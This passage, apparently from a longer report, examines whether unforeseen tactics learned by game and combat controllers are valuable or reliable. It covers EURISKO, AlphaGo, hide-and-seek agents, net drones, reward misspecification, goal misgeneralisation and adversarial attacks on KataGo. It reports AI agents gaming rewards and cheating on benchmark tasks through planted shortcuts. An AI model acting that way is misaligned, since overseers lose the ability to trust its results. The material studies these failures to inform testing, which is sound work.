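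In one of EURISKO's simulated battles, the only survivor on one side was a lifeboat so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it. EURISKO turned this into a design rule and put one such ship in its fleet. If a battle went badly, the tiny ship could hold the line while the rest withdrew for repairs. The program also exploited the casualty rule, under which a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. It designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

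Most opponents surrendered early. The organisers banned repairs for 1982, and Lenat won again, this time mainly with fast ships that had no armour. According to Johnson, the organisers then told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

EURISKO had help from Lenat, who read through its results about every 12 hours of machine time, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%. A fleet similar to EURISKO's but less extreme came second in 1981, so at least one other entrant had moved in the same direction.

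The second case is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. DeepMind had trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, improved it with reinforcement learning through self-play, and combined it with a search through possible continuations. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, farther in than players normally make that kind of move. Commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and DeepMind reported that the program had estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play the move.

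AlphaGo's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37 equals 13.3 bits of surprise. A probability that low is not remarkable by itself, because the board still had about 325 empty points. If 300 of them each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, a human would choose one of the 300 about 3% of the time, and it would usually be a blunder. Move 37 was remarkable because it was both unlikely and good. The estimate was also a forecast of human play, not of what AlphaGo's designers thought AlphaGo would do. Lee won the fourth game with the help of a move to which AlphaGo had also given about a 1 in 10,000 chance, so a human could surprise the program in much the same way.

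### When both sides learn

Many surprising tactics come from training against an opponent that is also learning. *Classifier systems in combat* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2000), an early military example, describes a search for new tactics for the X-31, an experimental jet that could still manoeuvre under control after its wings had stalled. The learning classifier system kept a population of if-then rules, and a genetic algorithm recombined the rules that did well in simulated one-on-one combat.

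The X-31 learned to use post-stall flight successfully against a conventional fighter. Test pilots liked the results but pointed out that the opponent never changed its strategy. Smith and colleagues then let both aircraft learn. Both developed interesting strategies, but these were hard to judge because of the "red queen effect", in which each side's progress hides the other's. If the win rate stays at 50%, both sides may be getting much better, or they may be cycling through the same strategies.

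It is hard to know how unforeseen these manoeuvres were, because the researchers who call them novel were looking for post-stall tactics in an aircraft built for post-stall flight. The real X-31 had already made a 180-degree post-stall turn with a radius of 475 feet, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *April 29, 1993*. That flight provides little evidence about whether the learned tactics would have worked against a live opponent.

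In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams trained by self-play in a simulated world of walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. None of the rewards or penalties depended directly on the boxes or ramps.

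| Strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it in place | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box | About 380 million |
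| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had believed that locking the ramps would be the last step. Quanta Magazine reports that they had predicted the chasing and the forts, but not the surfing. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* adds that the company had not known its environment supported some of these strategies. The researchers recalled all this after the event, but their accounts agree, and they had no obvious reason to publicize a gap in their own simulator.

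Box surfing worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allowed this even when they were not touching the ground. An agent standing on a box could hold on to it and move both itself and the box. Some agents exploited more obvious errors in the simulated physics. Packt Hub, citing OpenAI's list, describes hiders that forced ramps out of the play area and seekers that launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

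The sequence also depended on the training conditions. When the researchers randomised the environment less, fewer of the strategies appeared.

### Drones that catch drones

The closest recent case to a military task is a study of net-carrying drones. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained one quadcopter to catch another of equal agility. They presented the work at a conference on AI for defence in Rennes in 2025 and published it in March 2026. Gavin works at Thales, the French defence company.

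The pursuer earned 10 points for a catch and lost 30 for crashing or leaving the arena. It also lost small amounts for its distance from the target, for touching the target with anything but the net, and for violent commands. The evader's reward was roughly the reverse, with an extra penalty for flying near the walls. Training the two policies against each other took about an hour and a half on one computer.

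In simulation, the evader learned to dive, climb, turn sharply, stop suddenly and feint. The pursuer learned to turn its net towards the evader, although nothing in the reward function specifically rewarded this. It also learned to catch with either side of the net, so it did not have to turn round when the evader slipped behind it.

Turning the net towards the evader makes a catch more likely, because a flat net turned away from its target by an angle φ presents only cos φ of its full area, which is half at 60 degrees. Catches earn reward, which explains the turn. The use of both sides follows from the simulator's definition of a catch, which required only that the evader's centre come close enough to the net. The researchers specified neither tactic, but they do not record what they had expected, so it is unclear whether either was unforeseen.

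The learned pursuer caught the learned evader in 79% of 10,000 simulated episodes in a small arena. Flying straight at the evader worked 58% of the time, and a version of proportional navigation, the classic steering law for missiles, worked 38% of the time. But against a target that simply hovered in a large arena, the learned pursuer succeeded only 21% of the time, while flying straight at the target always worked. Gavin and colleagues suggest that the pursuer had probably never encountered a hovering target in training and kept steering as if it would flee.

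The real-world test was much more limited. A real pursuer flew in an indoor arena measuring 8 by 8 by 5 metres against an evader simulated on a ground computer. The same computer ran the pursuer's policy and sent it commands by radio, while cameras around the room supplied the drone's exact position. The pursuer made seven catches in 28 seconds without crashing, which the researchers identified from the flight logs. The pursuer's flying transferred to a real aircraft without retraining, but the test did not include a real drone flying the evader's feints or a net making physical contact with a target.

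Before these results, an evader trained without the wall penalty had quickly learned another unexpected tactic. It flew close to the walls, where the pursuer tended not to follow because leaving the arena carried a penalty of 30. The researchers responded by penalising only the evader for flying near the walls.

The follow-up, *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026), reports that three simulated pursuers learned to exploit that fix. They spread out, pushed the evader towards the edge of its permitted zone, and caught it when it turned back. They also learned to stagger their attempts, with one drone rushing in while the others hung back in case it missed. They caught the best evader 88% of the time, compared with 20% for the best hand-written method.

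The pursuers seldom surrounded the evader. Gavin and Bronz offer two explanations. The pursuers may have settled on direct attacks early in training, when the evader was still clumsy, and the evader's zone may have been too small to make encirclement worthwhile. Gavin and Bronz seem to have expected more encirclement, so its rarity may have surprised them.

Other papers on learned combat and pursuit tend to mention unexpected tactics only briefly. *AgilePE* (2026), a paper on drone pursuit, cites work on simulated drone volleyball in which teammates learned to switch roles. *TempFuser* (2023) reports that a simulated F-16 learned the flat scissors, in which two fighters weave across each other's path as each tries to get behind the other. The agent had no prior knowledge of this manoeuvre, which is familiar to fighter pilots.

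In the autumn of 2025, the X-62A flew with agents trained to dodge missiles. The agents had learned from billions of simulated missions, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Before about six live flights, students from the test pilot school watched the agents perform the expected manoeuvres in a simulator, Aerospace America reports. So even if a manoeuvre had surprised the designers during training, it need not have surprised the crew.

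### Where the surprises came from

The cases have four main sources of surprise, and the source largely determines whether a tactic would still work outside the simulator.

| Source of surprise | Examples | Would it survive in the real world? |
|---|---|---|
| A known tactic carried out beyond human skill | Falco's head-on gun attack | Yes, if real sensors and controls are good enough |
| A new combination of known elements | EURISKO's many small ships, move 37, staggered net attacks | Usually, if each element works |
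| A weakness of the opponent | Flying near the walls, pushing the evader to the edge of its zone | Only against opponents with the same weakness |
| An error in the simulator | Box surfing, launching off ramps, the crew of 101 | No |

The drone's feints probably belong in the first row, since human pilots feint too, but the study did not compare the evader with a human. The feints should also work on a real drone if it is as agile as the simulated one and can locate its pursuer. Locating the pursuer is the harder condition to meet, because each simulated drone had perfect information about the other. Falco's aim also depends on locating its opponent.

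Pushing the evader to the edge of its zone is unlikely to work outside the simulation. A real intruder loses no points for leaving the zone, so it would keep going. A physical boundary, such as a row of buildings, might have a similar effect, but the pursuers would have to avoid the buildings too. Staggered attacks seem more likely to carry over, since they rely only on the possibility that the first attempt misses.

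Catching with both sides of the net is a borderline case. The researchers have in mind a taut net that the pursuer releases when it makes a catch. The tactic is sound if the release mechanism works in both directions, but if it works in only one, the pursuer has learned in simulation to make catches that a real net would drop.

What counts as a simulator error also depends on the simulator's purpose. The crew of 101 was legal in Traveller, where only the rules mattered, but it would be useless on a real ship. Lenat said that most of what EURISKO found concerned loopholes in the rules and might have little application to real naval design. AlphaGo, by contrast, trained on the same game it played against Lee.

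Engineers can often identify a simulator error without a flight test. They can run the trained policy in a second simulator with different physics code, or add sensor noise and delays, and see whether the tactic still works. Box surfing, for example, would stop working if someone corrected the movement rule. A tactic that still works after several such changes is more likely to work outside simulation, although all the simulators could share the same mistake.

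### How to measure surprise

These cases do not show how often training produces unforeseen tactics, because researchers have more reason to write about a program that did something bizarre than about one that flew as expected. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) is a well-known collection of such stories from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. It began with a call for anecdotes on mailing lists, which is a good way to find surprises but not a reliable way to estimate how common they are.

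Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training projects produce a surprising tactic, and that researchers describe the tactics from 80% of those projects but only 10% of the others. The literature would then contain 40 accounts of surprising tactics and 95 of ordinary ones. A reader would conclude that about 30% of projects produce surprising tactics, when the true figure is 5%.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. A designer may remember being more surprised than they were, because it makes a better story, or may decide afterwards that the tactic was obvious. The geometry of the net turn, for example, is easy to work out once someone has seen the turn. EURISKO's is the only one of these cases with a clear earlier forecast that covered the same question and turned out wrong, and the game's designers made that forecast, not Lenat.

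A proper test would collect forecasts before training. Once the designers had finalised the simulator and the reward function, forecasters would write down in their own words what they expected the controller to do. The forecasters would include the designers, some pilots and some people who had only read the code. The organisers would then combine the answers into a list of tactics, add "anything else", and ask each forecaster for probabilities. Showing forecasters a list at the start could reveal tactics they would otherwise have missed.

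Each tactic would need a definition that software could apply to a flight recording. A head-on attack, for example, might be any shot from within 45 degrees of the opponent's nose. Baker and colleagues similarly tracked their agents' strategies by logging how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. The team would then train perhaps 20 controllers from different random starting points, because a single run might produce an unusual tactic by chance. It would publish all 20 results.

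Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to attacks from behind, 25% to attacks from the side, 10% to head-on attacks and 5% to anything else. The forecast's entropy is 1.49 bits, which is the average surprise the forecaster should expect if the probabilities are right. If 12 of the 20 controllers mainly attack head-on, 6 attack from behind and 2 do something else, the average surprise is 2.65 bits. The forecaster's stated uncertainty accounts for 1.49 bits of this, and the other 1.16 bits are extra surprise due to errors in the forecast.

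The same people should also forecast the results. If a forecaster gives each controller a 95% chance of beating a fixed opponent and 19 of the 20 win, the average surprise is only 0.29 bits, exactly what the forecast implied. That would be good evidence of a predictable end reached by unpredictable means. If the controllers lost half of their fights, the forecaster would have been wrong about both the means and the end.

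Including people who had only read the code would show whether a careful reader could have predicted the tactic, as one probably could have with Falco's. If none of them predicted it, the designers would have had to train the controller and watch it to discover the tactic.

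## Whether the end is as predictable as it seems

People who call a trained controller's means unpredictable often add that it reliably pursues its objective. They are assuming that the reward function captures what the designers wanted, that the policy learned that goal rather than another that coincided with it during training, and that the policy will keep succeeding when opponents and conditions differ from those in training. A controller can win every ordinary test even if one of these assumptions is false, because ordinary tests mostly repeat the training conditions and measure the same thing as the reward function.

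### When the reward function rewards the wrong thing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a speedboat racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress through the course, but the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It drove in a circle, timed so that the targets were back whenever it arrived, and could score without needing to finish the course. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

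This is called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

Much more capable systems still do this. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) gave nine current AI agents hard assignments with a dishonest shortcut available. In one, the agent had to work out where a photograph was taken by looking at it, while a nearby file contained the coordinates. Averaged over ten kinds of task, cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

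These agents are language models that work with text and files, and the researchers planted the opportunities to cheat, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a flight controller would game its reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured rates of only 0% to 13.9% on different tasks and with older models. A finding about training is probably more relevant. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%.

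None of this requires a fault in the training algorithm, which reinforces whatever raises the score, whether it is a brilliant tactic or a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues point out that better algorithms make careful specification more important, because a poor algorithm may never find the intricate solution that exploits a small mistake. This is a problem for anyone whose confidence in the result rests on the controller's skill, as it does under Vingean uncertainty, because the skill that finds good tactics also finds loopholes.

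Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's move 37 and the upturned Lego block on one spectrum, and write that they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. This seems slightly too strong for the Lego block, because anyone could have asked the designers whether they wanted it stacked. But the answer would come from the designers' intention rather than from the behaviour or the score, and designers' intentions are sometimes vague.

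Falco's head-on attack, for example, was an excellent tactic if the goal was the strongest agent under the tournament's rules, but if the goal was to find tactics for real jets, it exploited a scoring rule that left out the danger of collision. The flight and the score are the same in either case. Heron had not foreseen the attack, so it can hardly have intended or forbidden it.

A rough practical test is whether the designers would want to change the formula after watching the behaviour. The organisers of the Traveller championship changed their rules after EURISKO's first win, but nobody wanted to change the rules of Go because of move 37.

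The best-known military story of specification gaming never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that attacked its operator for forbidding strikes. He later said that he "mis-spoke" and that it was a "thought experiment", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*.

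### When the policy has learned a different goal

Even with a perfect reward function, training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any, so the reward exactly matches the designers' goal.

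The researchers trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right. Then they put the coin in random places. The agent dodged obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. It had apparently learned to go right, which during training had always led to the coin.

The agent might have learned to go to the wall where the coin used to be, rather than to move right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, still heading right.

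This can be hard to see from a success rate. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, just by running into it. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 points plausibly came from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. A tester who saw only the agent's success rate might conclude that it was a mediocre coin collector. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

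Testing with the original reward function can expose goal misgeneralisation but not specification gaming. The boat in the lagoon scored very well on its reward function, so no amount of testing with that function would have exposed the failure. The CoinRun agent scored badly once the coin moved, so its original reward function could expose the failure, but only on levels where "go right" and "get the coin" lead to different places. On levels where they lead to the same place, misgeneralising policies tend to score well, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports for two similar games and most versions of a third.

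Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to a tactical problem. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as an end rather than as a means of opening chests. A fighter policy trained where good firing positions were scarce might similarly keep improving its position when it already had a shot.

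Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But designers have to know which coincidence to break. In CoinRun the obvious candidate was the coin's fixed position. An air combat simulator could contain hundreds of coincidences, such as opponents that always start at a similar height or never run low on fuel, and most of them will be harmless.

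It isn't always possible to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill. The learned drone pursuer that caught only 21% of hovering targets may have been aiming for where a fleeing target would soon be, or it may have been flying badly in a situation it had never encountered, and the catch rate alone can't distinguish the two.

### When an opponent looks for the weakness

KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play and is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat that copy. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

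The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

The attacker is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captures. KataGo's network misjudges these rings. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the ring is lost. So these defeats could not be predicted from KataGo's record against strong players or from its estimated chance of winning.

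The usual statistics for estimating failure rates don't help here, because they depend on the next game resembling the previous ones, and an opponent looking for a weakness will make sure it doesn't.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against an updated version. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version using more search.

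Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences against newly trained attackers:

| Defence | Attacker's win rate with 65,536 positions searched per move |
|---|---|
| Practice games that start from ring positions | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of training the attacker and the defender | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

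With less search, attackers beat the first two defences in about 90% of games. Each attack in the table was a variation on the ring. Tseng and colleagues could easily defend against any fixed attack, but nothing they tried stopped an attacker that could keep training. Since changing the type of network did not help, they suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may develop habits that those copies would not exploit.

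The weakness may not be specific to Go. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents for a card game were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The study included only one attempt per agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

It is unclear how far this carries over to combat. The attacker in Go needed a copy of its target and an enormous number of practice games, and an air force can try to deny an enemy both. When Wang and colleagues used their attacker unchanged against two other superhuman Go programs, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. An enemy might also get a copy of a drone's policy by recovering one that crashed. And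 if every aircraft in a fleet runs the same policy, a trick that works against one will probably work against all of them until someone retrains the policy.

### A controller that held up

Some learned controllers do work in situations they were not trained on. In the simulation study *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, Gaudet (2026) trained a policy to move the fins of an interceptor that has to hit a hypersonic weapon directly, with a hit defined as passing within 25 centimetres. During training the targets made sudden sideways steps, wove from side to side or jinked irregularly. The learned controller hit 95% of them, compared with 70% for a standard autopilot.

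Gaudet then widened the range of starting conditions, added two manoeuvres that were absent from training, and ran 5,000 simulated engagements for each case.

| Target's manoeuvre, with new starting conditions | Learned controller | Standard autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| The three from training | 92% | 73% |
| Weave with a changing frequency (new) | 92% | 58% |
| Vertical S, a weave with abrupt reversals (new) | 70% | 42% |

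The learned controller did better than the conventional design on both unfamiliar manoeuvres, and on one of them its performance did not drop. This is good evidence that learned controllers don't necessarily fail as soon as conditions are new.

Still, both new manoeuvres closely resemble the weave the policy had trained on, and its miss rate rose from 8% to 30% on the vertical S. The policy also had little room to pursue a wrong goal, because a conventional guidance law decided where the interceptor should go and the policy only worked the fins to get it there. It did worse than it had against either manoeuvre when Gaudet made the nose cone bend the incoming signal ten times as much as in the standard case. Its hit rate fell to 27%, though the standard autopilot's was only 11%.

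The targets also followed scripts, and none of them looked for the controller's weaknesses. In Gaudet's results, the controller scored 95% against weaving targets in general, but 63% against those that completed a weave every half second, the fastest rate in its training. An enemy who discovered this would weave at that rate every time, and the average over all weaves would no longer describe how well the controller performed.

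### An escort drone

An invented case shows how the three failures would differ. A drone escorts a tanker aircraft that refuels fighters. Its designers reward it with one point for each second that no hostile aircraft is within 50 kilometres of the tanker. In 1,000 simulated raids, the drone keeps the attackers out 98% of the time.

*The reward leaves something out.* In the simulator, the tanker's autopilot turns away from any aircraft that flies close to it. The drone learns to fly close to the tanker and drive it away from the front until the raiders can't reach it.

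*The drone has learned another goal.* Every raid in training came from the east, so guarding the eastern side always had the same result as guarding the tanker. The drone has learned to guard the eastern side.

*An enemy finds a weakness.* In training, every aircraft that turned away was going home, so the drone learned to break off when an aircraft turned away. Enemy pilots discover this and turn away at 60 kilometres, wait until the drone has started back, and then resume their approach.

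| Failure | What an observer would see | Would the success rate reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward leaves something out | The tanker drifts off its station and fighters go without fuel | No. It stays at 98% or improves |
| Wrong goal | A skilful patrol to the east while raiders arrive from the north | Only if the tests include raids from other directions |
| Enemy finds a weakness | The drone beats strong opponents, then loses repeatedly to a simple trick | Not before the enemy uses it |

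Pushing the tanker away also counts as gaming rather than good tactics only because the designers intended something else. A real tanker might well retreat from a serious threat, and a commander who valued the aircraft more than the fuel might approve.

The wrong goal could go unnoticed even in a test that included other directions. If one raid in ten came from elsewhere, and half of those raiders turned back for reasons unrelated to the drone, the overall success rate would be 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 93%. Evaluators could then mistake a drone that ignores three sides of the tanker for one that is slightly weaker overall. Sorting the results by direction would show a success rate of 98% in the east and 50% everywhere else, and a run without the drone would show that half the raiders from those other directions turn back anyway.

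### How much confidence is warranted

A long record of wins justifies high confidence that the controller will keep producing the result testers counted, against opponents and in conditions like those in the tests. More wins of the same kind add very little support for a broader forecast, which needs other kinds of evidence.

To support the claim that the reward expresses what was wanted, someone has to watch the controller and measure things the formula omits, such as the fuel delivered in the tanker example. The test pilots who found the X-62A's agents too aggressive provided this kind of evidence. It can justify fair confidence for a short, simple task such as a single interception, where little can go wrong that an observer would miss, but it justifies less for a long mission with many side effects.

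Testers can get evidence about which goal a controller has learned only from tests in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behaviour. A few hundred such tests can provide more evidence about the goal than a million ordinary ones. However, they cover only the substitutes that someone thought of, so the confidence they give depends on how varied the training was and how hard the testers looked for substitutes.

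A controller's record against ordinary opponents predicts almost nothing about how it will perform against an enemy who has studied it. KataGo could beat practically any human, but it won fewer than 3% of its games against one weak opponent trained specifically to beat it. The relevant evidence comes from a serious attempt to train such an opponent before the enemy does. Most of the successful attacks on Go programs used between 5% and 26% of the computing used to train the program they attacked, so a developer who uses 1% and finds no successful attack has only weak evidence that none exists.

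Gaudet's results are a more reasonable guide to a first encounter with an enemy who has not had that chance. They suggest a success rate somewhat below the one measured in testing, with occasional large drops. Confidence should then fall with each engagement the enemy survives or records, unless the developers retrain the controller at least as fast as the enemy learns about it.

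## The case that unforeseen tactics are valuable

The US armed forces count both surprise and simplicity among their principles of war. Simplicity means plans that everyone involved can understand. A controller that invents its own tactics may help with surprise, but it makes plans harder to understand.

The argument for valuing such tactics has four premises:

1. Opponents prepare for the tactics they know.
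2. Training finds effective tactics that people have missed.
3. Those tactics still work outside the simulator.
4. The advantage they give over the enemy is greater than the cost of surprising one's own side.

Officers and developers usually make only part of this case. In slides from *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, Javorsek (2021), who managed the AlphaDogfight Trials, called it "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. But he also listed "Safety/Novelty" among the challenges, so he seems to have considered novelty at least partly a problem. Ben Bell of Heron Systems came closer to making the full case when he said that a tactic can frighten pilots and still be effective. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, from RAND, a research institute that works for the US military, mentions that reinforcement learning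 could produce "unique solutions for human consideration" in mission planning. None of these statements implies that a tactic is better because its designers did not expect it.

### Surprising the enemy without surprising the designer

In July 1943, British bombers over Hamburg dropped bundles of aluminium strips that filled German radar screens with false echoes. The strips confused the German defences, but the British knew what would happen because they had tested the strips more than a year earlier. They had held them back for fear that the Germans would copy the idea.

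An advantage in combat requires the enemy to be unprepared, but not the designer, as a small pursuit game shows. An interceptor is closing on an intruder, which will break left or right. The interceptor must commit to a side before it can see which way the intruder goes. The table gives the interceptor's chance of catching the intruder.

| | Intruder breaks left | Intruder breaks right |
|---|---|---|
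| Interceptor goes left | 90% | 10% |
| Interceptor goes right | 30% | 70% |

If the interceptor always goes left, an enemy who notices will break right, and the catch rate will be 10%. If it always goes right, the enemy will break left, and the rate will be 30%. If it instead goes left with probability p, it catches an intruder that breaks left with probability 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), and one that breaks right with probability 0.1p + 0.7(1 − p). These are equal when p is one third, and both are then 50%. An interceptor that goes left a third of the time, at random, therefore catches half of all intruders whichever way they break, even if the enemy knows the odds.

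The designer wrote both manoeuvres, tested both and knows the catch rate. If someone makes the random draws before take-off and gives the list to friendly pilots, those pilots also know which manoeuvre the interceptor will make next, while the enemy has 0.92 bits of uncertainty.

Now suppose training finds a third option, an attack from below. It catches an unprepared intruder 80% of the time, whichever way the intruder breaks, but a prepared one only 40% of the time. At first the new attack adds 30 percentage points to the catch rate. Once the enemy has learned the counter, the attack does worse than the old mixture and the interceptor should drop it. If the enemy needs five encounters to learn, the discovery yields 1.5 extra catches in total. If the attack instead caught prepared intruders 60% of the time, it would be worth keeping for good, but most of its long-run value would come from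 its effectiveness rather than from surprise.

These numbers don't depend on whether the designer expected the attack. A designer who spends a month studying it still gets the 80%, as long as the enemy doesn't find out in the meantime.

If a tactic surprises the designers, that is some evidence that it will surprise the enemy. Experts on the other side probably overlooked it too, especially if both sides learned from similar manuals. But the tactic is still likely to surprise the enemy after the designers have studied it.

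There are two better reasons for letting a controller use tactics that nobody on its side has examined. One is secrecy, since an enemy can't steal a plan that nobody has written down. But this provides only limited secrecy, because the tactic is already in the trained network, which an enemy might recover from a crashed drone. The other is improvisation. A real fight will produce situations that no list of approved tactics covers, and a controller restricted to the list may have only bad options. It is hard to say how often this would happen, but it is a real drawback of requiring tactics to be studied first.

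### Have controllers found tactics that people missed?

Opponents prepare for the tactics they know, but preparation doesn't always help. Banger expected head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight final and still lost. A tactic that works even when the enemy expects it is worth more than one that works only until someone notices it.

The evidence that training finds tactics people have missed is strongest in games, as with EURISKO's fleet and AlphaGo's move 37, and thinner for military problems. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020), Zhang, Xu and colleagues at RAND trained agents on highly simplified missions against surface-to-air missiles. Without being told to cooperate, the strike aircraft learned to combine their attacks with the effects of jammers, which interfere with radar, and decoys, which draw the defenders' attention. But air forces have used jammers and decoys against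 missile batteries for decades, so the agents had rediscovered a sound tactic.

Zhang and colleagues also explain that a more unusual plan would be hard to check, because very few real missions against air defences have produced usable data and virtually all of those succeeded. An analyst therefore has almost no record of real failures to compare with simulated ones. The researchers warn that an agent's behaviour can change drastically depending on how its reward function is written.

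The best evidence from a real aircraft comes from the missile-evasion flights of the X-62A in autumn 2025. Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, told Aerospace America that the agents mostly did what he expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but sometimes made moves he did not recognise as traditional missile evasion. Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, described one such move. To go left, the agent banked right and pushed, instead of banking left and pulling. The crew floated out of their seats through a wide outside turn that ended in a dive.

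Pilots might overlook this turn because people tolerate being pressed into a seat far better than being lifted out of it. Pilots therefore normally roll the aircraft until they can pull back on the stick. Training does not rule the turn out unless the designers penalise it. Search may be most likely to find something new among the options that people excluded for reasons that don't apply to an uncrewed aircraft.

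The flights also give some support to the premise that learned tactics work outside the simulator. The developers trained the agents in many simplified simulations with randomised conditions, hoping the real aircraft would behave like some mixture of them. Wu and Wang both said the transfer to the real aircraft worked. But the missiles existed only in software, some scenarios were impossible to survive, and the project was not meant to measure how many missiles the agents avoided. The agent could fly its odd turn in a real jet, but it is still unknown whether the turn was better than the ordinary one.

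### What people learned from Go and chess programs

Studying a program's tactics before use would be pointless if people could not understand them. Evidence from board games gives fairly good reason to think they can.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one the Go program KataGo would have played, and scored it as 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between the two moves' estimated chances of winning. Professionals' scores rose comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory in 2016, and sharply afterwards.

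Professionals also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. For each game, the researchers identified the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the data. Before 2016, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After the arrival of superhuman programs, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11. Novel moves were still worse than familiar ones on average, but the gap had shrunk from 0.61 points to about 0.09.

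The players must have learned something more general than the program's specific answers. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed improvement. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, even though 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs caused the novelty and whether the novelty caused the better play, but no other explanation fits the timing as well.

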